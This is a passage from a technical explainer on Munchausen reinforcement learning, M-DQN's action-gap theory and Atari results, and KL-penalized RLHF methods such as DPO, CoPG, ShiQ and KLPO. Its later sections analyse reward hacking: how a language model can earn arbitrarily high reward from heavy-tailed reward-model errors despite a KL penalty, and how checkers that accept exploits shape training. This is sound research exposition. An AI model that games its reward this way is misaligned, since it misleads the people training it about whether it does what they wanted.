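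The rewriting also removes the need to store every past network, which had kept the averaging theory from being applied to neural networks. The Munchausen policy is a softmax of the current network's outputs, which the agent can compute exactly when the set of actions is finite. The q-function itself retains information about past policies, because each target includes the logarithm of the latest one. The network still has to fit that target, so the approximation error moves from the greedy step, where the analysis allows none, to the evaluation step, where it counts as part of ε.

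Vieillard and colleagues conclude that their averaging bounds hold for M-DQN, but this needs several qualifications for the agent they tested. The bound they highlight, which is linear in the horizon, requires α = 1. The agent used α = 0.9, so the weaker moving-average bound applies. Clipping breaks the substitution whenever it takes effect. The bounds also concern the softmax policy, whereas M-DQN acts ε-greedily, usually choosing the action with the highest q-value and occasionally a random one. The errors of successive networks also may not cancel.

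The ε-greedy rule was a practical choice. Early in training, all q-values are close to zero, so the softmax is nearly uniform. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that sampled its actions from the softmax never found any reward, so it learned nothing. In Seaquest, sampling worked better than the ε-greedy rule. Across all the games, sampling gave a slightly higher median score but improved fewer games.

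### How much the action gap grows

The Munchausen term also widens the differences between q-values. Since π_{k+1} is the softmax of q_k/τ,

τ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) = q_k(s,a) − V_k(s), with V_k(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(q_k(s,a)/τ)

The term is therefore α times the action's estimated advantage over a smoothed maximum. It is never positive, and it is most negative for the actions that look worst. Substituting it into the update gives

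q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_k(s′)] + α(q_k(s,a) − V_k(s)) + ε_{k+1}(s,a)

Conservative Value Iteration, a theoretical algorithm by Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2019), uses the same update but with an average instead of the sum inside the logarithm. This shifts all q-values by the same amount, so the policies don't change. Setting α = 1 gives a variant of Dynamic Policy Programming. As τ goes to zero, V_k becomes the plain maximum and the update becomes Advantage Learning, which Baird proposed in 1999.

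Advantage Learning is meant to increase the action gap, so that small errors in the q-values are less likely to change which action looks best. Bellemare and colleagues, in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), proved that a family of such updates preserves the optimal values and produces final action gaps at least as large as those in the original problem. Vieillard and colleagues calculated how much their method increases the gap. Their theorem gives a factor of (1+α)/(1−α), which is 19 at α = 0.9. This appears to be an algebra error, because the steps of their proof lead to 1/(1−α), which is 10.

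Without errors, π_k converges to the optimal policy π∗ of the MDP with entropy weight (1−α)τ, and q′_k converges to the optimal q-function q∗ of the same problem. By the definition of q′_k, it follows that q_k converges to q∗ + ατ ln π∗. The policy π∗ is the softmax of q∗/((1−α)τ), so its logarithm equals q∗/((1−α)τ) minus a quantity that is the same for every action in the state. Hence

q_k → q∗ + (α/(1−α)) q∗ − c(s) = (1/(1−α)) q∗ − c(s)

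because 1 + α/(1−α) = (1 − α + α)/(1−α). The published proof has (1+α)/(1−α) at this point. The quantity c(s) does not depend on the action, so it cancels from the gap.

The softmax temperatures confirm the smaller factor. In the limit, the same policy is a softmax of q_k at temperature τ and a softmax of q∗ at temperature (1−α)τ, so the gaps between action values must be 1/(1−α) times as large in q_k as in q∗. With α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03, if the values of two actions differ by 0.01 in q∗, the softmax at temperature 0.003 prefers the better one by about 28 to 1. A gap of 0.1 in q_k at temperature 0.03 gives the same odds, whereas a gap of 0.19 would give about 560 to 1.

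If two actions lead to the same next state and their rewards differ by d, each update turns a gap g between their estimated values into d + αg. With α = 0.9 and an initial gap of zero, the gap grows to d, then 1.9d, then 2.71d, and approaches 10d.

Gan, Zhang and Tan (2022), in *Smoothing Advantage Learning*, proved a more general formula that reduces to 1/(1−α) for plain Advantage Learning, as the corrected algebra predicts. Vieillard and colleagues give the larger factor in both the preprint and the conference proceedings, and they do not seem to have published an erratum. Their qualitative conclusion holds with either factor. The gap grows with α and becomes infinite at α = 1, which is a reason to choose α large but not too close to 1.

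Clipping limits the growth in practice. Once the gap reaches 1, the Munchausen term can add at most 0.9 to the original difference, so only gaps that start below about 0.1 grow tenfold.

Widening the gap can also be harmful. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) shows that when the wrong action looks best, the advantage term lowers the value of the truly best action, which can slow convergence. On a simplified version of the game Asterix, Gan and colleagues found that Advantage Learning made the gaps too large early in training. Vieillard and colleagues had measured gaps in the full game after training. Advantage Learning had the largest gaps but scored about 13,000, compared with 15,000 for DQN with the same optimizer. M-DQN had smaller and steadier gaps than Advantage Learning and scored 20,000. Vieillard and colleagues suggest that a uniform gap may matter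 more than a large one, but they caution that one game is not enough to draw conclusions.

### The Atari results

The main experiment in 2020 covered 60 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training per game and three random seeds. It used sticky actions, which add randomness by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. Vieillard and colleagues tuned α, τ and the clipping value on a few games and then kept them fixed.

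They also added the term to the Implicit Quantile Network (IQN), an agent that learns the distribution of returns instead of only the mean, and called the result M-IQN. The other baselines were C51, an earlier distributional agent, and Rainbow, which extends C51 with multi-step returns and more frequent replay of transitions that the network predicts badly. Scores are normalized so that random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

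| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 71% | 23 |
| C51 | 339% | 111% | 33 |
| M-DQN | 340% | 124% | 37 |
| IQN | 441% | 139% | 41 |
| Rainbow | 414% | 150% | 43 |
| M-IQN | 563% | 165% | 43 |

M-DQN beat DQN on 53 of the 60 games and slightly outperformed C51 without learning a distribution. M-IQN beat IQN on 40 games, but the median improvement was only 8.7%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find, both Munchausen agents scored zero, while IQN and Rainbow reached 500.

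The comparison with DQN overstates the effect of the Munchausen term because M-DQN also used Adam instead of RMSProp as its optimizer. Vieillard and colleagues examined this in an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one at a time. The next table shows the median improvement over the original DQN, where 100% means an increase equal to DQN's own margin over random play.

| Agent, trained with Adam | Median improvement over DQN |
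|---|---|
| Soft DQN | 26.8% |
| DQN | 33.6% |
| Advantage Learning | 44.6% |
| M-DQN | 45.0% |

Changing the optimizer alone gave an improvement about three-quarters as large as M-DQN's. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledged that DQN with Adam would be a better baseline, but kept the published DQN for their main comparisons to match the literature. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) also found, on the same 60 games with five runs each, that DQN did far better with Adam and a squared-error loss than with the original optimizer and loss.

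Soft DQN is the fairest comparison for testing the Munchausen term, because it uses the same optimizer and lacks only that term. In that comparison, the improvement rises from 26.8% to 45.0%. Soft DQN did worse than ordinary DQN with Adam, so the entropy bonus alone did not help, although Vieillard and colleagues did not tune its temperature separately.

Advantage Learning nearly matched M-DQN on this measure, but M-DQN had a higher human-normalized mean and median. The result does not show whether the benefit comes from averaging errors or from larger action gaps, because Advantage Learning does both. It increases the gap by the same factor, and Gan and colleagues' error bound for it contains a weighted sum of past errors, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel.

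Three seeds per game also leave considerable uncertainty. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reanalyzed the runs and found that the confidence intervals for the median scores of M-IQN and Rainbow "strikingly overlap". M-IQN's lead over Rainbow on that measure may therefore be partly luck.

### Later tests and uses

Obando-Ceron and Castro also tried the Munchausen agents on much smaller problems, where they could do more runs. On four classic control tasks, with 100 runs each, neither M-DQN nor M-IQN improved much on the agent it modifies. On five MinAtar games, with ten runs each, M-DQN did better than DQN, but M-IQN did no better than IQN. This matches the full Atari results, where the gain over IQN was much smaller than the gain over DQN.

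The term has since become a component of larger agents. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) combined Rainbow with six later improvements, including the Munchausen term with its original settings. The resulting agent, BTR, trains on 200 million Atari frames in under 12 hours on a desktop computer. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was 7.4 times the human level over 60 games, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. MEME and DreamerV3, which need more computation, reached 9.6.

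In BTR's ablations on five games, a larger network design called Impala made the biggest difference, and the other components generally mattered less. The Munchausen term had a strong effect in games that need precise control, such as Phoenix, where the player dodges many projectiles. Clark and colleagues measured what happened there when they removed it:

| Measure in Phoenix | BTR | Without the Munchausen term |
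|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 0.282 | 0.055 |
| States where one training step changes the preferred action | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| Score | 330,000 | 184,000 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap. The action gap was about five times larger with the log-policy term, which supports the theorem's prediction that the term widens the gap. The result does not confirm the exact factor, because the two agents learned different policies and clipping limits the gap. The benefit depends on the rest of the agent. In the 2020 study, Phoenix was one of the few games where M-DQN did worse than DQN.

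The method is harder to apply to continuous actions, which require a separate policy network that makes the greedy step inexact. In *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, Iwaki (2025) notes that a 2022 continuous-control method by Vieillard and colleagues with both KL and entropy penalties did not outperform methods with only an entropy penalty.

Iwaki first added the Munchausen term to Soft Actor-Critic without clipping, and the agent performed poorly on six simulated robot tasks. The two log-policy terms quickly became much larger than the rewards. The Munchausen term was the worse of the two because it uses old actions from the replay buffer, which can be extremely unlikely under the current policy. Automatic temperature adjustment worsened the problem by raising the temperature further.

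Passing both log-policy terms through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1 solved the problem. The agent with a well-chosen bounding function outperformed strong baselines that used entropy alone or no regularization. Iwaki also gave conditions under which such bounded updates converge in problems small enough for a table of q-values. The analysis suggests that M-DQN's clipped update converges too, and that bounding the next state's log-policy term, which M-DQN leaves unclipped, helps further.

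## What the theory says about the KL penalty in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. If it learns too much from that one reward, its performance elsewhere can drop, a problem that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimization. The usual safeguard is a reference-policy penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximizes

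E[R(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

where R is the reward and π_ref is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

### The language model as a regularized MDP

This objective fits the 2019 framework. In *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), on which Pietquin is eighth of 11 authors, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and each transition appends that token to the text. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty on the answer splits into one penalty per token. In each state the regularizer is Ω(π) = β KL(π‖π_ref(·|s)), which stays fixed throughout training.

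The derivation for the entropy penalty works here too and gives a softmax weighted by the reference model: π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β). Substituting this back gives the token-level recursion

V(s) = β ln Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/β)

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

with V equal to zero once the answer ends. Treating the whole answer as a single action gives the same optimum in one line:

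π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over answers drawn from π_ref. Nobody can compute it exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

R(x,y) = β ln[π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts that difference into a statistical model of human choices and trains the language model on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

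The recursion has no discount because language-model training usually sets γ to 1. The Bellman operator is then no longer a contraction, and the horizon 1/(1−γ) is infinite. Clavier and colleagues therefore use the fact that responses have finite length. They start with the last token, where there are no later choices to consider, and work backwards to the prompt. This proves that the optimal policy exists and is unique, but it does not extend the earlier error bounds, which assume γ is below 1.

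The bias bound still applies if the maximum length T replaces the horizon, but it becomes very loose. It is Tβ ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability that π_ref gives to any token. With 500 tokens, β = 0.05 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound allows a loss of 576 on a reward that may range only from 0 to 1.

Comparing π∗ with a policy that always gives the best answer y∗ yields a sharper bound. That policy incurs a penalty of β ln(1/π_ref(y∗|x)), and π∗ does at least as well on the penalized objective, so the expected reward of π∗ is lower than the reward for y∗ by at most that amount. The loss can still be large. For example, if only one answer is correct, with reward 1, and π_ref produces it once in a million tries, the optimal policy gives that answer only 2% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 99.8% at β = 0.05.

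Weakening the penalty does not make the answer easier to find. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that algorithms that learn by drawing samples from the model need, in the worst case, at least on the order of N draws, where N is the smaller of exp(R_max/β) and the largest ratio π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and R_max is the largest reward. In the example, N is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.05.

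### Fixed and moving anchors

The 2020 averaging theorem concerns the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so the anchor changes with each update. An example with two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, shows the difference. The starting policy gives them probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the penalty weight is 0.5. One greedy step multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², which raises its probability to 0.65.

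Repeating the step with a fixed anchor gives 0.65 again, but with a moving anchor each step multiplies the latest odds by e², so the probability keeps rising. After k steps, the moving-anchor policy equals the one a fixed anchor would give with weight 0.5/k. The last column of the table uses both penalties, each with weight 0.5.

| Step | Fixed anchor | Moving anchor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
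| 2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Limit | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy limits how far the model can move, but it does not average over earlier q-functions. The policy at each iteration is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), where q is the latest q-function, so an error in q affects the policy in full. The averaging theorem therefore does not justify this penalty by itself.

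It can apply when both penalties are present. The greedy step then maximizes

Σ π q_k − λ KL(π‖π_k) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

= Σ π (q_k + β ln π_ref) − λ KL(π‖π_k) + βH(π)

The second line is the greedy step with KL and entropy penalties, applied to the shifted q-function q_k + β ln π_ref. If the evaluation step subtracts both penalties too, adding β ln π_ref(a|s) to each side turns it into the corresponding evaluation step with reward r + β ln π_ref. The problem is now the KL-plus-entropy case with τ = β and averaging weight w = λ/(λ+β). Starting from π_ref, the policies are

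π_{k+1} ∝ π_ref exp(h_k/β), with h_k = w h_{k−1} + (1−w) q_k

and h starting at zero. The limit is still the fixed-anchor optimum, but a moving average of q-functions replaces the latest one.

This result is derived from the 2020 paper's equations but is not a theorem in that paper. It requires the paper's conditions: a discount below 1, an exact greedy step, a one-step evaluation with both penalties, and errors that tend to cancel. It also requires π_ref to give every token a positive probability, and very small probabilities can enlarge the part of the bound that depends on the initial guess. A finite-length version at γ = 1 would need its own proof.

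### Pietquin's language-model papers

Pietquin and his co-authors at Cohere used the closed-form solution to train language models on stored answers. Standard policy-gradient methods need new answers from the current model at every update, and generating them takes a lot of computation. These methods can reuse old answers by weighting each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it, but these importance weights make the updates noisy.

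*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024), by Flet-Berliac and ten co-authors including Pietquin, starts from the fact that, at the optimum, R − β ln(π∗/π_ref) equals β ln Z(x) for every answer to a prompt. In the two-answer example, this quantity is 0.41 for both answers. In its simplest form, the method (CoPG) takes two answers to the same prompt and minimizes the squared difference between their values of this quantity. The unknown Z cancels, as in DPO, but CoPG uses the rewards of both answers, while DPO uses only which one people preferred. The experiments covered text summarization and a small bandit problem, in which each action ends the task. The summarization experiment used a learned reward function as the ground truth, so it tested how well CoPG optimizes a reward, not whether people liked the summaries.

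ShiQ works token by token and needs only one answer per prompt. It treats the model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities, as q-values. Clavier and colleagues adapted the Bellman equation in three steps:

- They added β ln π_ref to the reward, so that the softmax of the trained logits is the optimal policy and the reference model is not needed when generating text. They credit this change of variables to the Munchausen paper, whose added term uses the current policy instead of a fixed one.
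- They corrected for the starting point. Adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged but alters the q-values. Without a correction, training would change the reference model's logits even if every reward were zero and the policy already optimal.
- They summed the equation from each token to the end of the answer, because a one-step update passes a final reward back by only one token at a time.

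With a single reward at the end, the result for every position t in an answer is

β[v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] = R(x,y) − β ln[π(y_{≥t}|s_t)/π_ref(y_{≥t}|s_t)]

where v is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, v_ref is the same for the reference model, and y_{≥t} is the rest of the answer. ShiQ minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. At the optimum the equation holds for any answer that π_ref could produce, whichever model wrote it, so training needs no importance weights.

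A small grid world shows the advantage of working token by token. When the only reward was 7 at the goal, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all reached it. When the reward was split into 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both.

Clavier and colleagues then trained Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ matched CoPG with less information per prompt, while DPO reached a more limited range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, another collection of scored answers, DPO got similar rewards to ShiQ but moved much further from the reference model. ShiQ worked best there with β between 0.0075 and 0.03, while CoPG and DPO worked best with larger values. On BFCL-V3, which tests sequences of software calls over several turns, ShiQ outperformed multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. That test set had only 40 examples,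 so the ranking is tentative. All training used stored data, and Clavier and colleagues note that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model, which is rare in practice.

### Does the penalty make learning cheaper?

Recent theory suggests that a reference-policy penalty can reduce the amount of data needed. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns the reward function while it acts. It estimates rewards optimistically, adding a bonus where it has little data. For single answers, they proved a bound on its regret over n rounds, measured on the penalized objective, that is proportional to

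(1/β) d ln(Nn)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how complex that set is. Earlier bounds grew like √n. After a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and ln n is about 14. The gain comes from the smoothness of the closed-form policy, as in Liu's bound on the number of samples. The factor 1/β works against it, and at β = 0.01 it alone is enough to cancel the advantage over √n at a million rounds, if the other factors are equal.

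Zhao and colleagues point out that large language models have improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. Their theorem is consistent with that observation, but so is the simpler explanation that the models had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining.

Liu's bound does not depend on π_ref, even if π_ref gives some actions tiny probabilities. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result because Liu assumes a simulator that can be queried at any state and action, so the agent never has to find a rare answer by chance. Liu also assumes known rewards and unknown transitions. In RLHF, the transitions are known, since they just append tokens, and the reward must be learned. The result is more relevant to agents that use tools with unpredictable outputs. Their states never recur because the text keeps growing, so Liu's leading error term grows with the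 square of the horizon instead of the cube.

### Anchoring to the policy that generated the data

Training such agents often means that some machines generate text with an older copy of the model while others update the newest one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the penalty from the older copy, μ. With λ for the weight, since this anchor moves, the best policy satisfies

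λ ln[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] = f(x,y) − c(x)

where f is the reward or another measure of how good the answer is. The method (KLPO) fits this equation by least squares to text that μ generated, which again avoids importance weights. Zhang replaces the unknown c(x) with the average of f under μ plus λ KL(μ‖π). In the token-level version, f is the advantage, whose average under μ is zero. Only the KL term remains, and the two models' next-token probabilities are enough to compute it. One answer per prompt is then sufficient, with no separate network to estimate values.

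Each exact KLPO step has the form of the moving-anchor greedy step, so repeated steps add up past advantages. But the 2020 averaging bound does not apply directly, because KLPO uses advantages that leave out the penalty, as TRPO and MPO do, and its least-squares fit is only approximate. KLPO also has no fixed reference, so its objective does not limit the total distance from the original model.

Many algorithms for training reasoning models, such as DAPO and Dr. GRPO, have no explicit KL penalty, but they clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that clipping has a similar effect to a KL penalty, because a ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε keeps the KL divergence below about ε²/2. But these algorithms clip relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, so the bound limits each update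 and not the total change over training. The total can grow large, as it did with the moving anchor in the example, which went from 0.65 to 0.99.

Oh and colleagues use the closed form to score an agent's steps. At the optimum of the reference-penalized objective, β ln(π∗/π_ref) equals the advantage of an action, so they compare the agent's probabilities before and after training. These scores outperformed measures of the model's confidence on five benchmarks. For models trained with clipping alone, however, those results are better evidence for the method than the ε² argument is.

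### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty may fail to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

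The reason is that a small shift towards very rare answers adds little KL divergence. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t². A policy could behave like π_ref 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose answers overrated by more than a million. This raises the average reward by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same shift would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million.

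Kwa and colleagues proved that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have such errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. A pass-or-fail test has bounded errors, so it avoids the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause, but it can still accept wrong answers. The closed-form optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the odds between a correct answer and an exploit that passes the test stay the same as in the reference model. The penalty therefore helps only to the extent that exploits were rare in the reference model.

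### Training without the reference penalty

The other objection comes from practice, where developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to improve learning, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training. These models learn from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of a reward model. Regularization has since returned with large-scale tool use, but it is now meant to limit drift from the policy that generated the data instead of from a fixed reference.

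The one-in-a-million example shows why developers might drop the reference penalty. If checks are reliable, the penalty mainly keeps the model from learning to give rare correct answers more often. Removing it has a drawback, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Rate or Fate?* for GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In their model without a KL penalty, training drives the probability of wrong answers to zero whenever the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments that deliberately added errors to the checks showed the same reversal in a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code.

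Without a reference penalty, the correct answer that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, even with a good checker. The penalty prevents this because answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions under π∗. A developer who wants varied solutions therefore has a reason to keep the penalty even when the checks are reliable. With or without it, training cannot produce an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability.
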